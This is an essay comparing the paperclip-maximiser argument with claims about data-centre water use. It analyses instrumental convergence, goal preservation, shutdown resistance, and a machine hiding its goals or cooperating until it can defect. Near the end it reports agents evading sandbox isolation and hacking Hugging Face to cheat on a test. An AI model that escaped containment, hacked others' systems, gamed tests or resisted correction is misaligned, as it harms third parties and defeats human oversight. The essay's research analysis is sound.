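# The paperclip maximiser and data-centre water use: when an AI worry stays useful though its facts are weak

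## Two disputed worries about AI, and what "useful" means

The paperclip maximiser and the claim that AI data centres drain water supplies are two widely repeated worries about artificial intelligence. Critics have disputed the premises of both, often with good reason, but people still repeat them. Some of those people would not defend every claim in the worry they repeat, but would call it a useful heuristic, meaning a simple rule, picture or argument that guides judgement without a full analysis. That defence might hold for one worry and not the other, and it is hard to tell without knowing which claims have failed and what "useful" means.

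The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, and its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pictured it turning the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The machine hates no one, but it has a use for the things people need to live, and its goal gives it no reason to leave them any. People who tell the story fear that an AI system will pursue something other than what its developers or users intend, which is called misalignment, and that it will be so good at it that nobody can stop it.

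The other worry is that the spread of AI will take water from places that cannot spare it, and that everyone who uses a chatbot shares the blame. A data centre is a large building full of computers that store files and run programs for people elsewhere. The computers run hot, and many data centres cool them by evaporating water. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use large language models, which are programs that have learned patterns from an enormous body of text and use them to write a reply to a request, or prompt. In the popular version of the worry, each prompt uses a whole bottle of water. *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) discusses this figure as one that its originator has given up. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) makes the more careful case that the problem is mostly where data centres are built, since two-thirds of new data-centre construction since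 2022 has been in areas already under high water stress.

Andy Masley, an independent writer and former physics teacher, has addressed both worries. He has spent much of the past two years disputing popular statistics about AI's water use. He also comes out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and calls himself "very worried about risks from advanced AI".

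This puts him in an odd position, and he reports that many people ask why he doesn't simply go along with the mistaken water claims for the sake of AI safety. The question is fair, because if advanced AI is dangerous and anger about water makes people wary of AI, the anger may do some good even if the claims are wrong.

### Premise, conclusion and remedy

A worry about AI has premises, a conclusion and a remedy. The premises are the claims that the argument relies on. The conclusion is the danger that they are supposed to establish. The remedy is the action that people use the worry to recommend, such as a regulation, a pause or a building ban.

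Suppose a man comes home, smells gas and blames the hob. His premise is that the hob leaks, his conclusion is that the flat is dangerous, and his remedy is to get everyone out. An engineer then finds that the hob is fine but a pipe behind the boiler is cracked. The man's premise was false, but his conclusion was true and his remedy was right. Now suppose the hob does leak, and he responds by switching on the extractor fan. His premise and conclusion are both true, but his remedy is dangerous because the fan could ignite the gas.

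A mistake in one part can spoil the others, but does not always do so. Although the man's premise was wrong, his conclusion still held because he had smelled gas, which was evidence of a leak whichever appliance was at fault. If he had smelled nothing and had only read that hobs of that make were unsafe, the engineer's visit would have left him with no reason to worry.

The premises of the paperclip argument include the claims that a machine could become far more intelligent than any person and that such a machine could have almost any final goal, however pointless. The conclusion is that a powerful AI with the wrong goal could be catastrophic. Accepting all of this does not commit a person to a particular remedy. People who want a pause in AI development now appeal to this danger, but Bostrom ended his 2003 paper by recommending that humanity build superintelligence "with great care, as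 soon as possible", because he thought it could help against other threats, including advanced nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, in an interview with Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence*, he still saw no need for any particular regulation of superintelligence. A person can also want a pause for other reasons while thinking the paperclip story silly.

The remedies proposed for the water worry vary even more widely. Some people give up chatbots. Water Foundation wants companies to report their water use and developers to pay the full cost that their buildings impose on water systems. It also supports moratoriums, which are temporary legal bans on building data centres, and counts at least 11 US states where legislators had introduced bills for one by early 2026. These remedies do not all rest on the same premise. A person who gives up chatbots to save water relies on a figure for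 water per prompt, but a town that asks a developer to pay for a bigger water main relies on the capacity of its own waterworks, so its case holds even if the per-prompt figure is badly wrong. A town council therefore learns little from hearing that the water issue has been "debunked" until it knows which premise was refuted.

### Three things people mean by "useful"

A person who calls a worry a useful heuristic might mean one of three things. The first is that it points inquiry at a real problem, though perhaps not the one people expected. The second is that it is a safe rule for action, one that people do well to follow even if the belief behind it is often false. "Never eat a wild mushroom you can't name" is a rule of this kind. Most wild mushrooms would not kill anyone, but people who follow the rule give up a few good meals to avoid the ones that could. The third is only that the worry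 rallies people, by getting them to a public meeting or making them care about a subject they had ignored.

Both worries are useful as pointers to real problems. Bostrom told Ford that the paperclip example is "a stand-in for a wider category of possible failures", in which a system does what someone asked but produces a result nobody wanted. Researchers can study that problem without relying on the paperclip example. Even Masley, a critic of the water worry, grants in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* that individual data centres can sometimes strain a local water system, as other industries do. He thinks this problem is ordinary and manageable, and that the national attention it gets is far out of proportion.

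Both worries look weaker as rules for action, for different reasons. Rationing one's own prompts takes little effort and, on Masley's account, achieves next to nothing. In the conversation with Bateman, he compares it to a friend who wants to cut his emissions as far as he can and so shuts his laptop three and a half minutes early every day. The mushroom rule, by contrast, occasionally prevents a death. The paperclip story does not single out an action. "Be careful what you ask of a very powerful machine" is safe but vague advice. "Don't build the machine" is definite, but people disagree about how much it would give up, since a world without superintelligence would also lack any cures or protections it might have brought.

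The water worry rallies people. The political scientist Yascha Mounk (2026), in *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, finds it "astonishing" how often water is the first thing that comes up when he talks about AI with people outside the field. In November 2026 Gerry McGovern's opinion piece *Drought and data centres* linked the two ahead of a Europe-wide day of action against data centres. Water Foundation reports that local campaigns in the United States led to the cancellation of 20 proposed projects, worth $41 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Water was only one of the concerns often cited in those campaigns, so not all the cancellations can be attributed to it. It may not even be what motivates the people who cite it, as the title of The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* suggests.

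The paperclip story has a more mixed record here. Bostrom told Ford that when he was writing his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, people would dismiss the whole topic as science fiction. He doubted that so much talent would have entered the field if nobody had first raised its profile. His account is evidence that publicity helped, but it does not show how much of that publicity came from the paperclip story. The story also puts some listeners off. LessWrong is the web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, and even its wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, acknowledges that the machine's behaviour may look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence, though it adds that the behaviour is stupid only by the standard of human goals.

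A worry can be useful in one of these senses but not in another, and sometimes the success causes the failure. Mounk describes people who believe AI cannot take many jobs or threaten anyone's life because the industry will run out of water first. They have rallied around AI's water use, and caring about it has stopped them from thinking about what the systems might do. Somebody who hears that the water figures are wrong and replies "well, at least it gets people to pay attention" has switched from one sense of "useful" to another, and the reply is a good one only if the attention goes to something helpful.

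### A thought experiment and a measurement

The paperclip story is a thought experiment and the usual water claim is a measurement, so it would be a mistake to treat both worries simply as alarming claims with poor facts behind them.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes a thought experiment as imagining a situation, letting it run, observing what happens and drawing a conclusion. Nobody has to be able to carry it out. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, that was not the edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. He concluded that space has no edge and must be infinite. The argument fails because Lucretius overlooked that a space can be finite and still have no edge, just as a circle has a finite length and no end. The fact that nobody has ever stood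 at the edge of the universe with a spear doesn't affect the argument. According to the encyclopedia, critics can object to a thought experiment because its set-up is faulty or because its conclusion doesn't follow.

The remark that no company would ever build a paperclip superintelligence is true but irrelevant, because the story was never offered as a forecast. According to LessWrong, the story uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because paperclips, unlike a cure for cancer, don't stir feelings that might distract the listener.

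A thought experiment can show whether a scenario is possible, but not how likely it is. In a paper also called *Thought Experiments*, the philosopher Rachel Cooper treats the exercise as an attempt to build a consistent model of a scenario. The scenario is possible if the attempt succeeds and impossible if it runs into a contradiction. This matches Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence with such a goal "seems perfectly possible". But to justify spending money on the danger, one also needs some reason, beyond imagination, to think that real AI systems could come to have badly wrong goals. The criticism that the paperclip worry has a weak factual basis deserves an answer when it means that the imagined machine works in a way that real ones do not, or that people have taken a story about what could happen as evidence of what probably will.

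A claim about water use can be corrected in a way the paperclip maximiser can't, because anyone with access to the records can check the figure. In her bestseller *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao gave a water figure for a planned data centre near Santiago, Chile, that WIRED (2025) reported appears to have been a thousand times too high because of a confusion over units. Hao thanked Masley for pointing out the error.

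Even with the right units, a figure can measure the wrong thing. Water withdrawal is water taken from a source, whether or not it is later returned. Water consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. Masley gives the example of a cup of lake water, which the lake loses if the water is boiled away but not if it is poured straight back. Direct use is water used at the data centre itself, and indirect use is water used elsewhere to generate its electricity or make its chips. Honest totals for the same building can differ widely because one includes the power station and another does not. These measures are easy to confuse, and Masley has had to flag a figure in his own chart of American industries because his source had mistaken the steel industry's withdrawal for its consumption.

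The two cases are not entirely distinct. The paperclip argument includes claims about how software comes to have goals, and researchers can test some of them on existing systems. Measurement can't settle one version of the water worry. An essay from the Prindle Institute describes a "Water Waster 3000", a machine that uses drinking water every day to spin a wheel connected to nothing, for the pleasure of the few people who like to watch. Most readers will call it a waste whether it uses one gallon a day or a thousand. Someone who objects to AI on these grounds can accept every number Masley gives and still object, but they have to defend the claim that a chatbot is about as useful as the wheel.

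## The paperclip argument, step by step

Bostrom gave the paperclip maximiser only two short passages in his 2003 paper. In one, he warned readers not to assume that an artificial mind would have human motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, he wrote, but it might also want only paperclips and "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". In the other, he listed ways that building a superintelligence could go wrong. He attributed the paperclip case to "a well-meaning team of programmers" making a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, but didn't say what the mistake was.

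Bostrom's remedy was to give the first superintelligence a philanthropic goal, which he expected to last. Someone who cares about you would refuse a pill that made him want to hurt you, because he still cares when he decides whether to take it. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a philanthropist, since it would then make fewer paperclips. Bostrom therefore thought humanity's whole future might depend on the goal the machine started with.

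Bostrom later set out two general claims behind the paperclip story in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. By "intelligence" he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most intelligent agents would probably pursue some of the same means, because those means help with so many different final goals. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

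Bostrom argued in a footnote to the 2012 paper that asking for fewer paperclips might not help, because even a machine whose goal was exactly 32 might never stop. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a million instead. If the machine has made them and is 99.9999% sure that it counted correctly, a recount would make it 99.99999% sure. That gain is less than one in a million, but stopping gains nothing, so a machine whose only goal is to have made a million paperclips keeps recounting. Better checks need more sensors and computers, which need more materials, so the machine again takes what people need to live.

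This works only if recounting has no downside under the machine's goal. Bostrom wrote in the footnote that the machine would go on testing as long as no other action had a higher expected value, and in the book he made an exception for an AI whose goal penalises very wide effects on the world. A deadline would also limit the recounting, because a machine that must have a million paperclips in a warehouse by six o'clock can't improve its result by counting them at seven. It might still do a good deal of damage before the deadline.

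### A bad order or a bad lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, reads the story as one about an AI that nobody told to make paperclips. According to LessWrong, he says its makers were trying to give it some other goal, and it ended up with one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. Most people think the story is about a foolish order, in which somebody asked for paperclips and got them, but Yudkowsky says this misses the point. He has some claim to say what the story meant, because LessWrong now traces it to a message he sent to a mailing list, although an earlier version of the entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), credited Bostrom with the first description.

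Yudkowsky's version makes more sense given how developers build modern AI. They set a system tasks, score its attempts, and let an automatic procedure adjust it until the scores improve, rather than writing a goal into it line by line. A system can score well for reasons its developers did not foresee. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a simple program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, because the target was sensible but the system learned a different one. In an outer alignment failure, the target itself is wrong. Thorstad's example is a program that earned its reward for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head.

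LessWrong's wiki now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer", after the tiny paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles it makes. The new name makes it harder to assume that somebody told the machine to make them, because nobody would ask for molecular squiggles.

The two readings call for different precautions. If the danger is a bad order, people can word the order more carefully, cap the quantity, set a deadline or tell the machine to ask before doing anything drastic. Bostrom's 2003 proposal to make philanthropy the machine's explicit top goal also fits this reading, because it assumes that designers can give the machine a goal they choose. If the danger is a bad lesson, these precautions are not enough, since the machine may not be pursuing the goal in the order at all. Developers would need training methods that reliably produce the goal they intend, and some way to inspect what a system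 has learned to pursue. Watching its behaviour is not enough, because a system that had learned to pursue squiggles would have a reason to hide this from anyone able to retrain it.

A common objection is that a superintelligence would surely understand that nobody wanted the whole planet turned into paperclips. This is a fair reply to the story of the foolish order, if developers can build a machine that acts on what people mean. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's version, because his machine makes squiggles even though it understands that nobody wants them.

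### The argument in five premises

Neither story is yet an argument that anything of the kind will happen. Such an argument needs roughly five premises:

1. Orthogonality: a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including one that people would find pointless. (Possibility)
2. Unlimited goal: a superintelligence that people actually build will probably have a final goal that leaves out human welfare and that it never counts as finished. (Likelihood)
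3. Instrumental convergence: a machine with such a goal will probably seek resources, survival and control on a scale that is disastrous for people. (Likelihood)
4. Power: it will probably be capable enough to get them. (Likelihood)
5. No correction: people will probably fail to notice and fix the mistake in time. (Likelihood)

Replacing every "probably" with "possibly" makes the argument much easier to defend, but its conclusion is then only that a catastrophe could happen. In 2014 Bostrom suggested the stronger claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that Bostrom never set out the full argument for this and claimed only that its outlines were beginning to show.

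The premises also all have to be true at once. If each of the last four had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. Even a 6% chance might be enough to act on, but it would not make the outcome the default.

Orthogonality is the easiest of the five steps to defend, though it has critics. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong post asking readers to find mistakes in a philosophy paper, combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligence is possible and would escape human control. A critic can reply that "intelligence" means different things in the two claims. A machine that could outwit all of humanity would need a very general intelligence, which might include the ability to ask whether paperclips are worth making. On this view, orthogonality is plausible only for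 the narrower skill of working out how to reach a given goal.

Bostrom's best answer is that a machine that predicts and plans better than anyone is dangerous whether or not it deserves to be called wise. Thinking about its goal would not necessarily lead the machine to change that goal, either. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Most people would call that irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, and knowing that others find his indifference absurd would not by itself make him care about pain on Tuesdays.

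### Drawing a goal at random

Orthogonality leaves open which goal a machine will have. Some people argue that if intelligence is no guide to goals, we should treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. Salib and Goldstein (2025) set out this argument and then criticise it in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*.

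This does not follow, because a machine's training might fix its goal even if its intelligence doesn't. A letter could end up in any of millions of letterboxes, but most reach the right one because somebody wrote an address on the envelope. Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that we could predict a superintelligence's goal if its designers were competent enough to give it the goal they wanted, or if they made it by copying a human brain. He added that orthogonality is a claim about what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice.

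The idea of a random draw is also hard to make precise, because there are infinitely many possible goals and "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to weight them. A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early draft of Gallow's paper, commented that the only weighting that isn't arbitrary is the one that real training methods produce, and that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. Thorstad makes a similar point with a man who could help an old lady across the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list of things he could do doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal.

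Defenders of the argument can drop the assumption that an AI's goal is drawn at random and still worry. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. The desire for keys and the desire for open chests, for example, produced the same behaviour until keys became plentiful. Training therefore only partly determines which goal a system ends up with. Bostrom also thought that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than anything like human values.

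Thorstad answers that the key collector was a very simple program, and that a system trained on nearly everything people have written is much less likely to make such a crude mistake. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people value, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would pursue, since Yudkowsky's machine could give the same answer. Salib and Goldstein think that learning to imitate people has pulled language models towards human-like goals, but that newer training, which rewards correct answers however the system reaches them, could pull them away again. Finding out how far it has done so requires tests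 on current models.

### Gallow's random superintelligence

Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and works out which choices she would probably make.

He represents Sia's desires by giving every possible world W a number, D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies her. A world is a complete history, including everything Sia does in it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of P(W) × D(W) over all worlds, where P(W) is the probability that W comes about if she performs that act. Sia is perfectly rational, so she picks the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow draws the numbers at random, assuming that every world has the same expected rating, that a rating is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and that her rating of one world is independent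 of her rating of another.

For any two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. If her choice is between seizing the world's power stations and watering a plant, the odds are even, because for every set of desires that favours the power stations there is an equally likely set that favours the plant.

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to rank highest. The roll of one die is as likely to beat the average of ten dice as to lose to it. But against two such averages, the single die comes first more than a third of the time, because a single roll is very high, or very low, more often than an average is. An act with a certain result resembles the single die, and an act with many possible results resembles an average. Gallow shows that if Sia's ratings follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional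 to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. This square root is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results and 0.5 for four. Sia therefore leans slightly towards acts that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, her chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.

This is the first of what Gallow calls the thesis's "grains of truth". He doubts that it makes Sia more dangerous. A world without people might be more predictable, but the result of trying to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back, which is hard to foresee.

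Gallow also finds that Sia favours choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she rates the prizes independently and from the same distribution, the first has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. Gallow shows that this preference needn't lead her to protect her own life. In his example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if she survives, brings the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with the roulette, so if she settles on a whole plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

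Some truth remains in the argument, because Sia does tend to keep her desires as they are. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she is certain to take the first. Changing them leads to one possible world, while keeping them lets her choose between two others. If her ratings of the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best world is one she can reach by keeping her desires. Gallow expects a similar result in many other decisions, and he thinks the tendency to preserve desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

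A bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. Gallow concludes that his grains of truth may give some reason to worry, but do not make catastrophe the default outcome.

### What the defenders can answer

The best reply to Gallow came from another reader of his draft, who argued that the result about even odds compares one complete plan with another, while instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. A traveller with random tastes is as likely to prefer one particular holiday as another, but if most of the holidays on offer are abroad, most such travellers will start by getting a passport. In the same way, almost all of Sia's best plans might start with getting better technology, even though no single plan is favoured.

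Gallow replied that two opposing biases apply in such a case. More plans may begin with getting technology, which makes that first step more likely, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader then proposed a fully predictable world in which technology adds no new choices and only makes each later action ten times as strong. Neither bias would apply there, and the reader still expected nearly every version of Sia to want the technology. The reader did not prove this, but I see no reason in Gallow's results to rule it out.

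Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the argument's defenders firmer support. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about. He proves that if one situation offers every gamble that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation's range extends the other's in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Given some simplification, survival usually passes this test, because a working machine can either act or do nothing, while a destroyed one can only do nothing.

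Tarsney and Gallow reach different results partly because they let their agents care about different things. Tarsney's agents care only about how things turn out. Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care about how she gets there, so she might hate running power stations and refuse to do it even if it would help her. Tarsney suspects this possibility changes little, since a machine we know nothing about is as likely to enjoy gaining power as to dislike it.

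His own results are limited because real options often can't be ranked by power. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two buttons. The first button lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second raises the chance of any one outcome to a quarter and leaves the rest at one in twelve. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes should press the first button, which guarantees it a good one. An agent that wants only one of them should press the second, which gives it a chance of one in four instead of one in nine. Without knowing the agent's goal, nobody can say which button gives it more power. This problem shrinks as an agent nears absolute power, since it could then bring about nearly any outcome it chose. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about a machine that could take over the world than about one among many rivals.

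Thorstad accepts that power is useful and asks how far an agent would go to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument leads to catastrophe only if machines would sacrifice humanity for more power, and a proof that power is useful doesn't show that they would. Defenders can reply that a paperclip maximiser has no such scruples because it cares only about paperclips. That is true, but it means the argument depends heavily on the unlimited goal, since a machine that cared even moderately about people might value power and still leave them alone.

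Thorstad also tests a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which some people take to show that most agents would resist being switched off. In their model, being switched off is a single dead end and staying on leads to many further states, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave and where it can only count sheep. By the same theorem, most ways of assigning rewards then favour entering Dreamland. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make a dangerous machine harmless. But if a clever machine would not prefer Dreamland, because it would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

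### Power and correction

In 2003, Bostrom had reasons for expecting the machine to achieve its goal. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would leave the first superintelligent machine without rivals. He also wrote that even if its makers confined it to a computer with only a text screen, it might persuade them to let it out.

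He was more cautious in 2012, when he wrote that a machine may not find gathering resources worthwhile if it can't yet do so easily or has to compete with others of similar ability. Salib has argued that an AI couldn't guarantee that a smarter successor would share its goals, just as we can't guarantee that a smarter AI would share ours. An AI that wants to keep its goals might therefore avoid making itself more powerful.

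Defenders of the argument reply that a weak machine can wait until it is stronger. Bostrom imagines one that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people while that gets it more digits, and stops as soon as it expects to get more by destroying them. Its earlier good behaviour would have been little evidence of how it would act later.

Gallow's concession helps the defenders most on correction, because a machine that tends to keep its desires has a reason to stop people from changing them. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Roughly, a machine that gives up paperclips is not failing to pursue a goal it has, since it no longer has that goal. Bostrom's example of the friend with the pill suggests the reply that the machine decides whether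 to give up its goal while it still wants paperclips, and can see that doing so will mean fewer of them.

I find the reply convincing for a true paperclip maximiser, which judges every option by the expected number of paperclips. But a machine can resist correction only if it has the means. If several systems of similar ability develop over many years, people may catch a bad one while they can still retrain it or switch it off, but if one system pulls far ahead within days, they may not get a second attempt.

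## What current AI systems show about the paperclip picture

Bostrom and Yudkowsky described the paperclip maximiser years before anyone built a large language model, so they had no real system to compare it with. Salib and Goldstein made the comparison in May 2025 and found little resemblance. As they read the classic argument, a machine that gets much better at reasoning should also become a maximiser, pursuing a single goal as far as it can. Language models got much better at reasoning without becoming maximisers. Salib and Goldstein found it hard to imagine Claude, Anthropic's AI model, fetching a user some paperclips and then recounting them until it had used up the world.

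They thought this came from imitating people, and feared that newer training could undo it. In that training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics, and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, learned in a similar way and found strategies that people sometimes can't understand.

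Another worry doesn't depend on an AI having strange goals. People fight wars over scarce resources, and an AI with goals much like ours might fight people for the same reasons. One proposed remedy is to let capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that they gain more from cooperation than from force. This would do little to restrain a real paperclip maximiser, which would keep a contract only while doing so led to more paperclips.

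### How consistent are the mistakes?

A paperclip maximiser fails people in the same way every time. If a model's mistakes go in a different direction on each attempt, a single wrong goal is a poor explanation for them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

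Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

Incoherence = Variance / Error

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its mistakes have no common direction.

Suppose two models each have to put 100 paperclips in a box. Model A puts in 110 every time, so its bias is 10, its variance is 0 and its error is 100. Its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 0. Model B puts in 98 half the time and 114 the other half. Its average is 106, so its bias is 6 and its squared bias is 36. Each box is 8 away from that average, so the variance is 64. The error is also 100, but the incoherence is 0.64. Asking Model A for ten fewer paperclips would fix its error, while asking Model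 B for six fewer would still leave every box wrong by 8.

Multiple-choice answers aren't numbers, so Hägele and colleagues used the probability a model gave each option. They measured bias and variance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Two other measures gave similar results. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

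Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were hard science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, including how a model would respond to being disconnected. On all of these tasks, the models' errors were more scattered when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked the same question about disconnection repeatedly, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

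Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each science question and each software repair into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more scattered. Setting a model to think for longer slightly reduced the scatter for most models. Averaging several answers also reduced it, but that is little help when an agent, a model that takes actions by itself, has already made a mistake such as deleting the wrong file.

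The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, they learned where the lowest point was faster than they learned to move towards it steadily. The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

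Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

### What survives the criticism

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects to the word "incoherent". The word ordinarily describes someone muddled and ineffective, but the paper uses it for a model whose remaining errors are scattered, however few or small they are. If Model B improved until it put in either 99 or 101 paperclips, its error would fall from 100 to 1 but its incoherence would rise from 0.64 to 1, though nobody would call it muddled. The post points out that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. A superintelligence that almost always got its way could have a very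 high incoherence, so a high score is no reason to feel reassured about such a machine.

Inconsistent behaviour doesn't show that an agent has inconsistent goals. A burglar who tries a different window every night looks inconsistent to a neighbour who records only which window he tries, but his goal each night is to get into the house.

The LessWrong critic also accuses the paper of emphasising the results on model size that suited its argument. In most experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In the valley experiment, the small models went wrong because they couldn't do the task, which tells us little about a capable machine with a different goal. A reply from the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that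 some passages overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead, and the revised summary calls its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent".

Hägele and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. Only a tiny share of the ways a complex system could behave involve steadily optimising one thing, so they think nobody should expect an AI to do it without considerable effort. This is the random-draw argument again, used here to reassure, and it has the same weakness. The critic quotes Claude Opus 4.5's rebuttal that systems able to produce grammatical English are a tiny share too, yet training finds them. AI companies are also putting considerable effort into systems that can stick to a difficult task for a long time.

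Scattered errors can also have very different causes. One agent reads a warning but loses track of it thousands of words later, so repeating the warning just before the decision would probably help. Another never asks the question that would have revealed the danger, and needs to learn when to stop and check. A third has all the facts in view and still chooses badly. Only the third is much like the paperclip maximiser, and the incoherence score can't distinguish it from the other two.

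The finding about longer reasoning still stands, because the critic doesn't dispute it and it held when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. It is decent evidence that no single wrong goal caused most of these models' mistakes on these tasks. But the models date from 2025, and the main tasks had right answers that were hard to fake. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tests. They expect the second part to dominate where developers have chosen an objective badly, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve, so a model could keep getting better at pursuing the wrong objective.

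### Agents that keep going

A system is reward hacking when it scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In a well-known early case, a program that was supposed to win a boat race learned to collect the same targets repeatedly without finishing.

A far more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The company had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, and most of them from each other. The agents got around both restrictions, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this kind of cheating a primary driver of the incident. The AI publication Transformer called it "a textbook case of misalignment", because the models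 pursued the goal they had been set by doing something their developers did not want.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the test also checked how a solver reached the answer. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check this, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

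This is uncomfortably close to the behaviour that Salib and Goldstein had found hard to imagine 14 months earlier. The agents already had what they were after, but kept using other people's computers to make sure it would count. They did so because they were wrong about how their work would be marked, whereas Bostrom's machine recounts its paperclips because it values any extra certainty, however small.

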